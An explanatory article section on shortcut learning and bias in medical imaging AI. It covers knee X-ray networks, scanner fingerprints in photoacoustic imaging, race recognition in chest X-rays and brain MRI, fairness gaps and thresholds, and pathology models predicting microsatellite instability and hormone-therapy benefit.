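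A heat map can mislead even when it highlights the right region. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study, covered different parts of medical images and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. It found no sign of a shortcut for glaucoma, but a network could still have been using the wrong feature within the correct region.

### Beer, refried beans and pain

The Osteoarthritis Initiative is an NIH-funded US study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are likely to develop it. Two research teams trained networks on its X-rays to predict something radiologists can't see, and one team presented its result as a warning while the other presented its result as a discovery.

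Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling published the warning in 2024. According to *AI thinks it can tell whether you drink beer* in Medical Economics, they used more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a 2026 article on the language of AI, describes the networks' accuracy as moderate.

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* names differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinic among the likely cues. Hill also mentions clues to race and sex, and the networks could predict the year an X-ray was taken. Such cues are enough to produce a result like this. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of participants at one clinic avoid refried beans and 40% do at another clinic of the same size. A network that recognises only the clinic would predict bean avoidance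 with an AUC of 0.65.

The prediction would be correct for those participants, but it would not show that beans affect knees. Some of the cues may even be anatomical. If more men than women drink beer, a network can predict beer drinking from sex differences in bone shape, much as a network that detects sex in the retina could predict smoking on Kumejima.

It has long been unclear why Black patients with osteoarthritis report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, makes their pain worse, or radiologists' grades miss damage inside it. Radiologists usually use a grading scale developed decades ago from studies of white British patients. In 2021, Emma Pierson, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues trained a network to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee instead of the radiologist's grade.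 They tested it on 1,295 people whose X-rays were not used in training.

On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on average. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade, so the grade explained 9% of the original gap. Among patients with the same network score, it was 6.1 points, so the score explained 43%. According to National Academies slides on the study, the reasoning is that if an image of the knee predicts pain, the pain is in the knee.

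Hill's result shows that this step isn't valid on its own, since the same reasoning would locate beer drinking in the knee. The pain network therefore needs other evidence, and Pierson's team provided some. Its score still predicted pain after they controlled for race, income and education, and within each group it predicted pain better than the radiologist's grade did. They found no sign that the score depended on one recruitment site, on body mass index or on marks in the image. Known X-ray features accounted for 73% of the variation in the score, so most of that variation reflects features radiologists already measure. A damaged joint can also cause pain, whereas nobody has proposed how eating refried beans could change an X-ray.

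These checks make it likely that the network detects some real damage. The 43% is less secure, because of how such a figure arises. Controlling for a score gives:

remaining gap = raw gap − c × (difference in average score between the groups)

Here c is the change in pain that goes with one point of the score among patients of the same race. For the network, the last term is 10.6 − 6.1 = 4.5 points. This term is larger if Black patients' knees have more hidden damage. It is also larger if the network detects race, as other networks can from X-rays, and adds a few points to every Black patient's score because Black patients in the training data reported more pain. Those added points would account for part of the gap without reflecting any damage in the knee. The score's ability to predict pain within each racial group proves that it isn't only a measure of race, but race could still contribute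 to the 4.5 points.

Another of the team's experiments has the same ambiguity. When they removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained about 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologist's grade did, compared with 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large, diverse sets. Without Black patients, a network can learn neither what damage is common in their knees nor that race is associated with pain, so either could explain the drop. The network trained without Black patients still beat the radiologist's grade, which is better evidence for hidden damage because that network could not have learned to link race with pain.

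The same doubts apply to both studies, but Pierson's team tested some of them. They could not say which features of the knee the network used, and they noted that the result needed confirmation in other populations. Identifying a feature would help most, because other researchers could then measure it in new patients and look for it with another kind of scan. If doctors chose which severely painful knees to replace by the network's score instead of the radiologist's grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11% to 22%. The extra operations would help only if the network is detecting real damage. Hill told Dartmouth Health that the "burden of proof just goes way up" when researchers use such models to discover new patterns in medicine.

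### Why removing one shortcut leaves another

Attempts to remove the shortcuts from the knee networks had little success. Hill said that if researchers keep a network from learning one cue, "it will instead learn another it previously ignored."

While a marker in the corner of an X-ray predicts the label well, little error remains for training to correct, so the network gives other cues little weight. If someone covers the marker and retrains the network, the error returns, and training increases the weights on whichever cue now reduces it most. That cue could be the disease, but it could equally be the border or the contrast. In the same way, the pneumonia model would have shifted weight to wheezing if its asthma input had been removed.

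A leftover cue does not have to be very good. In the pneumonia data, knowing the hospital for certain gives an AUC of 0.86. If a faint trace identifies the hospital correctly in only a share a of the X-rays from each place, the same calculation gives:

AUC = 0.5 + 0.36 × (2a − 1)

A trace that identifies the hospital correctly 90% of the time still gives an AUC of 0.79, and one that is correct 80% of the time gives 0.72. The network trained on both hospitals did only slightly better (0.733) among NIH patients, where the hospital was no help and the network had to use the lungs or some other cue. Nearly every trace of the hospital would have to be removed before the disease became more useful to learn.

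*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out that more data of the same kind may not help either, since a larger dataset repeats the link between hospital and disease. Breaking that link is more effective. DeGrave and Janizek recommend in Physics World that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. If the rates of disease are also similar across hospitals, a model can still recognise the hospital, but this no longer helps it much in predicting the disease. This was the case in the middle row of Zech and colleagues' experiment, where the AUC was about the same at the training hospitals and in Indiana.

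### Photoacoustic scanners and newer networks

In October 2026, Yesil reported in *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* that networks had recognised individual scanners of the same model and used this to predict disease. The underlying study, published in June, was *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026). Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue emits as it absorbs the light, which reveals blood and its oxygen content. The researchers used images of the calves of 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs.

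Two scanners had produced these images. One had broken sensors and a ring-shaped noise pattern, and the other had sensors that responded slightly too early. Bender and colleagues corrected the images in five steps, which removed most of the visible differences. A network still identified the scanner with an AUC of 1.0. When it was given only a square of three by three millimetres, its AUC was 0.98 for images taken with several wavelengths of light and 0.74 for images taken with one.

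The corrections also show how one cue can replace another. The statistical dependence between the images' main patterns and the scanner fell from 0.440 to 0.189 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their dependence on the patient's sex rose from 0.067 to 0.103. Their dependence on the disease stayed at about 0.04. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (2025) had already examined sex as a shortcut for the same disease.

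Yesil illustrates the danger with one hospital that scans healthy volunteers and another that scans patients. The study itself, by Bender and colleagues, was less extreme. All the participants came from one hospital in Erlangen, Germany, and about half of those on each scanner were ill. The researchers created the link between scanner and disease by varying which people they used for training. In one version, the correlation was 0.5, which with equal groups means that 75% of the people on one scanner were ill and 25% on the other. The network trained on this data did well when the test group had the same imbalance, but its AUC fell steadily as the imbalance weakened or reversed. The share of healthy people it classified correctly differed by 50 percentage points between the scanners.

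The bias was already noticeable at a correlation of 0.25, an imbalance that could easily arise by accident in a small study. The bias appeared at such a low correlation partly because the disease was much harder to detect (AUC about 0.77) than the scanner. The scanners were also less alike than they appear in Yesil's summary. They were different versions of the same model, and only one had the European CE mark, so two identical machines might be harder to tell apart.

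Bender and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a transformer, the newer type of network behind today's large language models. Their transformer was small and trained on a few hundred people, so we can infer little from it about the effect of size. RETFound's loss of accuracy on cropped photographs is more direct evidence about larger models.

With balanced training data, the network in the photoacoustic study classified patients about equally well on both scanners. Its early layers still encoded which scanner was used, although its predictions no longer relied on this much. That could matter if other developers reuse those layers for a new task with unbalanced data. A shortcut in one foundation model can spread to many diagnostic models built on it. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 set of tools, addresses this risk by finding shortcuts in the internal values of medical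 imaging models.

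## Chest X-rays that reveal a patient's self-reported race

Pierson's team could not rule out that their knee-pain network was partly detecting race, because networks can recognise race in X-rays. Radiologists can't, and most had assumed that X-rays contain no information about it. In 2022 researchers showed that ordinary networks can identify race from chest X-rays almost without error, but could not find which features the networks used. Later studies have traced part of this ability to the way hospitals take and process X-rays. The evidence that networks use race to diagnose disease is much weaker than the evidence that they can recognise it.

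### What the networks could recognise

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, define race as a social, political and legal construct that combines how people identify themselves with how others see them. They used patients' self-reported race, not genetic ancestry, and studied Asian, Black and White patients. They left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded this group differently. A network could predict such a label from any property of the image that differs between the groups, including properties that reflect how ill the patients were or which machine the hospital used, so it need not have found anything biological.

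| Type of image | Patients | AUC, same source as the training data | AUC, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 208,991 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 1,326 | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| X-ray of the neck | 997 | 0.91 | not tested |
| Mammogram | 27,160 | 0.81 | not tested |

The paper's summary reports AUCs of 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for CT and 0.81 for mammograms. It labels them all as external validation, but the ranges include results on patients from the same source as the training data, and all the mammograms came from one source. The chest X-ray models still performed well at other hospitals, and that result is based on three large collections.

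### Explanations that predicted too little

Gichoya and colleagues listed properties that might differ between racial groups and tested how well each one predicted race without the image.

| Information used | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | at most 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |

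The chest X-ray networks still predicted self-reported race when some of these properties were held constant. Their AUCs were 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body mass index and 0.91 to 0.95 among patients whose X-rays had no finding.

Bone density was a promising explanation, since Black patients have denser bones on average and dense bone looks bright on an X-ray. The researchers cut off the top 40% of the brightness scale so that bone no longer stood out, but the AUC for recognising Black patients was still about 0.95. They could not check whether traces of bone remained in the images.

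These tests rule out each property as the main explanation, but a network can combine many weak cues. If the cues are independent and their values follow bell curves, the number of equally good cues needed to reach a given AUC is:

number of cues = (z(target AUC) / z(AUC of one cue))²

Here z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It is 0.385 for an AUC of 0.65 and 1.88 for an AUC of 0.97, so 24 non-overlapping cues, each with an AUC of 0.65, would together reach 0.97. Real cues overlap, so more would be needed. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

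### X-rays that no longer look like X-rays

The researchers next filtered the images to find out what kind of detail revealed race. A low-pass filter blurs an image by removing fine detail, while a high-pass filter removes the broad shapes and leaves edges and texture. Networks trained on low-pass images predicted race well until the blur was severe, and those trained on high-pass images did so even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the pictures were X-rays.

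The AUC stayed above 0.95 when the images were shrunk to as little as 160 by 160 pixels, and the networks still did better than chance at four by four pixels, when an X-ray consists of 16 numbers. Added noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80.

Cropping the images did not trace the information to a single region either. The researchers divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares, and in most cases the networks could predict race from one square almost as well as from the whole image. Covering the regions that heat maps had highlighted lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. Networks did better with the area outside the lungs than with the lungs alone, and best with both.

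Information this widespread could come from the body or from the equipment. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, small regions of an X-ray were also enough to identify the hospital. Gichoya and colleagues argue that equipment does not explain the result for race. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or type of machine could still recognise race, and the networks also worked at other hospitals. They add that in two of the three chest X-ray collections, all patients were X-rayed in the same places and in the same way, "presumably independently of race".

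That presumption is the weak point. A hospital may use portable X-ray machines for its sickest patients and fixed ones for everyone else, as Mount Sinai did. If the share of very sick patients differs between racial groups, the type of machine becomes a cue to race. The cue would also work at other hospitals that use their machines in the same way.

### Shades of grey and the position of the patient

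Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether a model can predict race without the shapes in an X-ray. For each of 298,827 chest X-rays, they recorded only the percentage of pixels in each shade of grey. A model of many decision trees predicted race from these percentages with an AUC of 0.77, and a neural network had an AUC of 0.69.

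This can be consistent with the 2022 study, in which average brightness had an AUC of 0.5, because an average contains much less information than a full count. For example, an evenly grey picture can have the same average brightness as one that is half black and half white.

The AUC of 0.77 can't be attributed to equipment alone. The shades of grey depend on the machine, the X-ray dose and the software that adjusts the contrast, but also on the patient, because a larger body or denser bone absorbs more of the beam. Counts of grey also fall well short of an AUC of 0.97. By the formula above, reaching it would take six or seven independent cues of this quality.

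In a 2024 study, William Lotter examined how X-rays are taken and processed. He found that technical settings such as the view were major contributors to race recognition, according to Sutariya and Petersen (2026) in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. The beam usually enters through the back of a standing patient, but in bedside X-rays it generally enters from the front, which changes the apparent size of the heart and the position of the shoulder blades.

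Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, tried to describe the differences in words. They trained a network that recognised race with about 75% accuracy, and selected the X-rays of White and Asian patients that it classified most confidently. Their system then captioned samples of 20 X-rays from each group, proposed differences, and scored how well each proposal fitted the complete sets. The leading differences for White patients included implanted ports ending just above the heart and breathing tubes at a certain height in the windpipe. For Asian patients, seven of the top ten descriptions emphasised normal findings.

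The evidence from Shen and colleagues is too indirect to support their conclusion that race recognition is largely due to non-biological confounders. Their system builds on models trained with radiology reports, so its descriptions tend to cover what radiologists write down, such as tubes and clear lungs, and would probably miss a slight shift in grey levels. On a benchmark with known answers, its top description scored only 47%. The researchers compared sets of images without editing any, so they did not show that the network relied on the tubes. A port in one part of the chest also can't explain why almost any ninth of an X-ray was enough to recognise race in a 2022 study.

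The later studies undermine one conclusion of the 2022 paper, that race recognition is not due to imaging-related proxies, because the X-ray view and image processing clearly contribute. Nobody has shown that these account for an AUC of 0.97, or how much of the rest is due to anatomy.

### Anatomy and contrast in brain scans

In brain MRI, anatomy seems to matter more than the equipment for predicting race. Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, used existing networks to split each scan into an image that kept the brain's structure but evened out the contrast, and 512 numbers that described the contrast. They trained separate models on the full scans, the anatomy images and the contrast numbers to predict whether a participant was Black or White.

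The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of Black and White participants classified correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. When they trained and tested on all three datasets together, balanced accuracy was 0.91 for full scans, 0.93 for anatomy and 0.68 for contrast. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, it still ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 for anatomy. For contrast, it was at or near 0.5 in four of the six combinations, and 0.60 and 0.70 in the other two.

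Separating anatomy from contrast did not remove all the scanner information from the anatomy images. A model could use them to pick the right scanner group out of 15 42.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. One of the datasets also had only 84 Black participants. Still, contrast was so much weaker than anatomy at predicting race, especially in new datasets, that differences between scanners are unlikely to be the main explanation.

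Anatomical differences are not necessarily inborn, since illness and living conditions also affect the brain. These differences make information about race harder to remove from the images, because evening out the contrast would leave most of it in place and removing the anatomy could destroy the signs of disease.

### Recognising race and using it in a diagnosis

A network that can recognise race when trained to do so might still ignore it when diagnosing disease. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes", but they did not test this. They inferred it from their own result and earlier reports that X-ray models make more mistakes for some groups.

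An early version of their paper included a read-out test, which recovered race from the internal values of a disease network. The researchers concluded from this that such networks probably use racial cues. Glocker and colleagues repeated the test on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, using networks with very different training.

| What the network had learned from | AUC for race |
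|---|---|
| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78–0.80 |
| Disease labels, White patients only | 0.77–0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77–0.79 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.67–0.75 |

As with sex, the network trained on photographs did about as well as the disease network, so the result is no evidence that training on disease taught a network to detect race.

Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. Its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than that of the read-out from the disease-only network, but it detected disease no better. This suggests that race is not very useful for the diagnosis, although the disease-only network may already have had all the racial information it could use. In the joint network's internal values, the patterns that separated racial groups were also largely unrelated to the one that separated sick patients from healthy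 ones.

The researchers found no strong evidence that the disease networks used race, but they warn that their methods could miss weak use. A more direct test is to erase race from the networks' internal values and see whether the diagnoses change. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the difference between encoding a patient characteristic and using it.

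Foundation models may carry a greater risk of bias. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) found larger differences between racial groups in a foundation model's internal values than in those of a network trained only on CheXpert. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that another foundation model encoded age, sex and race more accurately than three experienced radiologists judged them from the same 480 X-rays.

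Sutariya and Petersen tried to reduce the encoding of race by preparing the images differently. They trained disease networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital, after blacking out everything but the lungs, cropping to a box around the lungs, or evening out the contrast. They then applied the read-out test to X-rays from the same hospital and from Stanford.

| Preparation | Race AUC, Boston | Race AUC, Stanford | Disease AUC, Stanford |
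|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Lungs only | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Cropped to a box | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Contrast evened out | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 |

The table supports a weaker claim than the paper's recommendation of cropping as an effective way to reduce racial shortcut learning. Cropping lowered the read-out by 0.03 at one hospital and not at all at the other, and the read-out measures whether the model encodes race, not whether it relies on race. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell slightly at Stanford but rose slightly in Boston.

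### Stronger encoding and larger fairness gaps

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) defines underdiagnosis as falsely declaring a patient healthy, which can leave someone without treatment they need. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether models that encode more about patients have larger differences in underdiagnosis between groups. For a model that detects a particular disease, the fairness gap is the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients it misses.

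The researchers trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, varying the finding, the patient characteristic, the training method and its settings. Among the models with reasonable accuracy, those whose internal values best predicted a characteristic tended to have the largest fairness gaps for it. The correlation, where 1 is perfect, was 0.71 for race in models that detect fluid around the lungs and 0.82 for age in models that decide whether an X-ray has no finding. The gaps between age groups were the largest, at up to 30 percentage points.

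This is better evidence of reliance than a read-out from a single network because it links the encoding of race to a difference in the predictions. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) bases a shortcut test on the same kind of correlation. But training settings that strengthen the encoding may also change the scores for other reasons, so the correlation doesn't prove that race itself caused the errors.

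Yang and colleagues then tried several corrections. Some give more weight to underrepresented groups or to the group with the worst results. Another trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal values, while the first network learns to prevent this. These methods worked well at the original hospital. In models that detect an enlarged heart, the best of them closed a gap of about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest patients with little loss of AUC.

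The improvement in fairness often disappeared outside Boston. The researchers compared fairness in Boston with fairness in other collections for 16 pairings of an X-ray finding with a patient characteristic. In five pairings, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly positively correlated with fairness elsewhere.

In one example, a model trained at Stanford classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A correction can balance the errors in the data it was fitted to, but those data don't show how much each group's error rate will change at a new hospital.

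Yang and colleagues found that developers with no data from a new hospital do better to choose the model that encodes the least about patients' characteristics, such as race, than the one with the smallest fairness gap. This held on average across 42 combinations of dataset, finding and characteristic. The evidence for race is more limited because only one of the five outside collections recorded it. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead authors, advises hospitals with enough data to train models on their own patients.

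### Equal ranking and unequal false alarms

A fairness gap can arise even if a model separates sick from healthy patients equally well in every group. In the following invented example, a model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and flags anyone who scores 50 or more. Everyone in group B scores ten points higher than the corresponding patient in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
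| Scores of healthy patients | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 |
| Scores of sick patients | 45, 55, 65, 75, 85 | 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sick patients flagged | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The AUC is the same because the order of the scores within each group is the same. Group B has twice as many false alarms, and group A has the only missed case. If the threshold for group B were 60, the two groups would have identical error rates.

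Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested how common this pattern is in 133 models, 117 of them for chest X-rays. They took nine public networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and fitted 13 simple classifiers for each network, one per chest finding. Each classifier had one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of positive cases in a validation set.

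Only the Boston and Stanford collections recorded race. Within each of them, none of the 117 models had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC. False alarms were a different matter:

| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant racial difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant racial difference in false alarms | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
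| Median difference in false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |

The last row compares the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates. If all groups had the same true rate, chance alone would typically produce a difference of only about four per 100 in Boston and three in Stanford.

When the researchers combined patients from both hospitals, 40 models did have a significant racial difference in AUC. Most of the Black patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. For a similar reason, Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network had a misleadingly high AUC in a combined test.

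The missed cases partly fit the explanation that the models simply give one group higher scores. In Boston, the group with the fewest false alarms also had the lowest detection rate in 60 of the 117 models, about twice as many as expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the models typically flagged 13 of every 100 X-rays without the finding for Hispanic patients and 28 for White patients. They also detected the finding less often in Hispanic patients (in 50 of every 100 X-rays that had it, against 70 for White patients). The pattern was weaker at Stanford (48 models, against 39 expected by chance), and neither hospital had a significant racial difference in detection rates.

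The test could also have missed moderate differences in AUC. In Boston, a difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be statistically significant, even before the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Glocker and colleagues found a lower AUC for fluid around the lungs in Black patients at Stanford, so AUC may not be equal across racial groups for every model and finding.

### Changing the threshold or retraining the model

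Retraining did little to reduce the difference in false alarms. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more networks, some with equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group and some with reports that had words for race and sex deleted. The typical difference stayed between 9 and 10 false alarms per 100 X-rays, and it was about the same for a network with random weights. That network can't have learned a racial bias in training, but its internal values still contain some trace of race, which the classifier fitted on top could use.

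Part of the difference could arise because the groups differ in age and disease. When Glocker and colleagues resampled their test patients so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, the differences for "no finding" largely disappeared. Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients in the same age band, X-rayed from the same view at the same hospital, and still found significant differences in false alarms in 88 of the 117 models. They did not match the groups on rates or severity of disease.

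They suggest that developers and hospitals check the threshold before retraining a model. In the example above, a higher threshold for group B fixes the error rates immediately, whereas a new model might have the same shift in scores. They did not test this remedy, but they report that Lotter reduced a racial difference in underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view. An advantage of that approach is that a hospital can apply it without knowing a patient's race.

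Equal error rates are not always the right goal. If the scores in the example are well calibrated, a score of 55 means a 55% risk in both groups. With a threshold of 60 for group B, a patient with that risk would get a follow-up examination in group A but not in group B. Yang and colleagues saw this conflict in their models for "no finding", where a smaller fairness gap between racial groups tended to come with a larger difference in calibration. But if group B's scores are too high for the actual risk, a separate threshold or a recalibrated score would correct an error. A hospital can find out which case applies only by comparing the scores with its own patients' diagnoses, which may be less reliable for a group that doctors already underdiagnose.

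## Tumour slides used to predict mutations, prognosis and response to treatment

Most X-ray networks predict findings that a radiologist could also see. Developers often use networks on tumour slides to predict things no pathologist can see, such as a mutation, the chance that the cancer will spread within ten years, or the benefit of a drug. A pathologist therefore cannot check these predictions by looking at the slide again. Networks predict some of these things well, but part of their success comes from features that merely accompany a mutation, and part may come from traces of the laboratory that made the slide.

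### One label for thousands of tiles

An ordinary pathology slide holds a very thin slice of tissue stained with two dyes. Haematoxylin colours the cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin colours most of the rest pink. Pathologists can see the shape of the nuclei, how far the tissue has lost its normal structure, and how many immune cells have moved in. They can't see a mutation itself, which may be a single changed letter of DNA, only its effects on the tissue, if it has any. Other mutations may have the same effects.

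Every patient with a biopsy already has an ordinary slide, but to find mutations, laboratories also sequence DNA or use special stains to show the proteins involved. The review *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E* describes these tests as expensive and slow, and adds that a biopsy often leaves too little tissue for them.

A scanned slide is too large for a network to process at once, so a program cuts it into square tiles. *Deep learning can predict microsatellite instability directly from histology in gastrointestinal cancer* (Kather, Pearson and colleagues, 2019) used tiles about a quarter of a millimetre wide. One of its collections yielded 93,408 tiles from 360 patients with bowel cancer.

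The molecular test gives one result per patient, and nobody knows which tiles of the slide show it. Kather and colleagues gave each tumour tile its patient's label, so many tiles had a label that nothing in them justified. They trained a network on single tiles and scored each patient by the share of tiles the network classified as positive. In one test set, tiles from positive patients had a median score of 0.61 and tiles from negative patients 0.29, but the two groups' scores overlapped widely.

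Many newer models learn how much each tile should count. A first network turns tile k into a list of numbers hk, and a second gives it a weight ak:

patient summary = a1·h1 + a2·h2 + … + an·hn, where the weights add up to 1

A final layer turns the summary into a prediction, and training compares only this prediction with the label. As a simplified example, suppose each tile has a single score instead of a list. If 50 of 1,000 tiles show an informative pattern and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.1, a plain average gives the patient a score of 0.14. Giving each informative tile 19 times the weight of any other tile raises the patient's score to 0.5, because the two groups then count equally. The weights can also be shown as a heat map of the slide, which has the usual limitations of such maps.

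No matter how a model combines the 93,408 tiles, they have only 360 independent labels. Any feature that all of a patient's tiles share, such as the shade of the stain, can predict the label as well as the tumour does.

### Microsatellite instability from an ordinary slide

Microsatellites are short, repetitive stretches of DNA. In some tumours, cells can no longer repair copying errors in these stretches, a condition called microsatellite instability (MSI). About 15% of stomach and bowel cancers have MSI, and these cancers respond unusually well to drugs that help the immune system attack the tumour. Kather and colleagues wanted to find patients with MSI because many hospitals did not test everyone for it.

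| Cancer | Patients tested | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach, same collection as the training data | 99 | 0.81 | 0.69–0.90 |
| Bowel, same collection, frozen tissue | 109 | 0.84 | 0.73–0.91 |
| Bowel, same collection, tissue in paraffin | 100 | 0.77 | 0.62–0.87 |
| Bowel, patients from south-west Germany | 378 | 0.84 | 0.72–0.92 |
| Stomach, patients from Yokohama | 185 | 0.69 | 0.52–0.82 |

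The German result is the most convincing. It comes from more than 20 clinics that supplied no training data, and the network did at least as well there as on the collection that supplied the training data. The Yokohama result might be little better than guessing. About 80% of the stomach patients in the training data were not Asian, and stomach cancer in Asia looks different under the microscope.

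The network's positive tiles tended to lie in regions with many immune cells and poorly differentiated tumour, which bears little resemblance to normal tissue. Pathologists already associate both features with MSI, but neither is specific to it. Among German patients without MSI, those with many positive tiles died sooner, although the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other variables. The network may partly have been detecting aggressive tumours in general.

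*Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of work published up to March 2026, covers 110 such studies. The French company Owkin turned the idea into a product, MSIntuit CRC. According to The Pathologist, a trade magazine, a blind test on 600 patients with bowel cancer found a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 46%. The software either labels the tumour stable, which means no further test is needed, or returns an undetermined result, which means the patient needs a standard test.

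If 150 of 1,000 patients have MSI, then at those rates 397 patients skip the standard test, including six who have MSI, and the laboratory runs about 40% fewer tests. The other 603 patients still need the standard test, which corrects the software's false alarms but can't catch the six missed cases because those patients don't take it.

MSIntuit received the marking required under the EU's current rules for diagnostic tests in April 2026, as LabMedica reported in *AI Precision Tests Deliver Cancer Risk Insights from Routine H&E Slides*. The FDA has not approved it, according to 360Dx in *Panakeia's AI Tech Shows High Agreement With Molecular Tests in Colorectal Cancer*. Owkin says on its *MSIntuit CRC* page that pathologists should not use the result as the primary diagnosis.

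### Who does badly and who benefits

Many men whose prostate cancer has not spread receive radiotherapy, and some also take drugs that suppress testosterone. This hormone therapy helps on average, but it can cause hot flushes, impotence and bone loss, and may harm the heart. Most men never develop distant metastases (tumours elsewhere in the body) even with radiotherapy alone, so doctors would like to know which men need the drugs.

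In cancer medicine, a predictive test identifies patients who will benefit from a particular treatment. A purely prognostic test, such as a marker linked to better survival on both an old drug and a new one, shows only who will do well or badly. A man's benefit from hormone therapy, for example, is the difference between his risk without it and his risk with it. Nobody can observe both, so researchers have to compare groups of men who did and didn't receive it.

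Hospital records are a poor source for that comparison because doctors chose who got hormone therapy. In an invented example, the therapy halves every man's risk of metastasis. Doctors give it to men with aggressive tumours, whose risk falls from 20% to 10%, and not to men with mild tumours, whose risk is 6%. In the records, metastases are therefore more common among treated men. A network trained to find the men who benefit would be learning from data in which the therapy falsely appears harmful. In a randomised trial, treatment is assigned at random, so men with the same test result are alike on average in both arms, and any difference in their outcomes beyond chance is due to the treatment.

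### The ArteraAI hormone-therapy model

In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (2023), Spratt, Tang and colleagues, many of them at the company Artera, built a predictive test using stored slides from five completed trials. One network learned to describe tissue from more than 2.5 million tiles, without any information about the patients. A second stage combined these descriptions with clinical data from 2,024 men to estimate how much hormone therapy would reduce each man's risk of metastasis. The researchers set the cutoff for a positive result so that a third of these men scored above it.

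The training data for the second stage came from two trials, one in which everyone received hormone therapy and one in which nobody did. Any difference between the two trials' patients or slides could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the drugs. To address this, the researchers validated the model on a fifth trial, which had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. They finalized the model beforehand and gave it to two biostatisticians, whom the paper calls independent although it lists both as working at Artera.

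The validation covered 1,594 men, half of whom the researchers could follow for 14.9 years or more.

| Test result | Men | Metastasis within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | With hormones | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 10.5 |
| Negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.5 |
| All men | 1,594 | 9.8% | 5.9% | 3.9 |

On these figures, doctors would have to treat about ten men with a positive test to prevent one metastasis, compared with about 200 men with a negative test. The difference in relative benefit between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

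The trial's two arms also show that the test is not merely prognostic. With radiotherapy alone, men with a positive test developed metastases at 1.93 times the rate of men with a negative test. With hormones added, the ratio was 0.72, and its confidence interval included 1. A purely prognostic test would have given about the same ratio in both arms.

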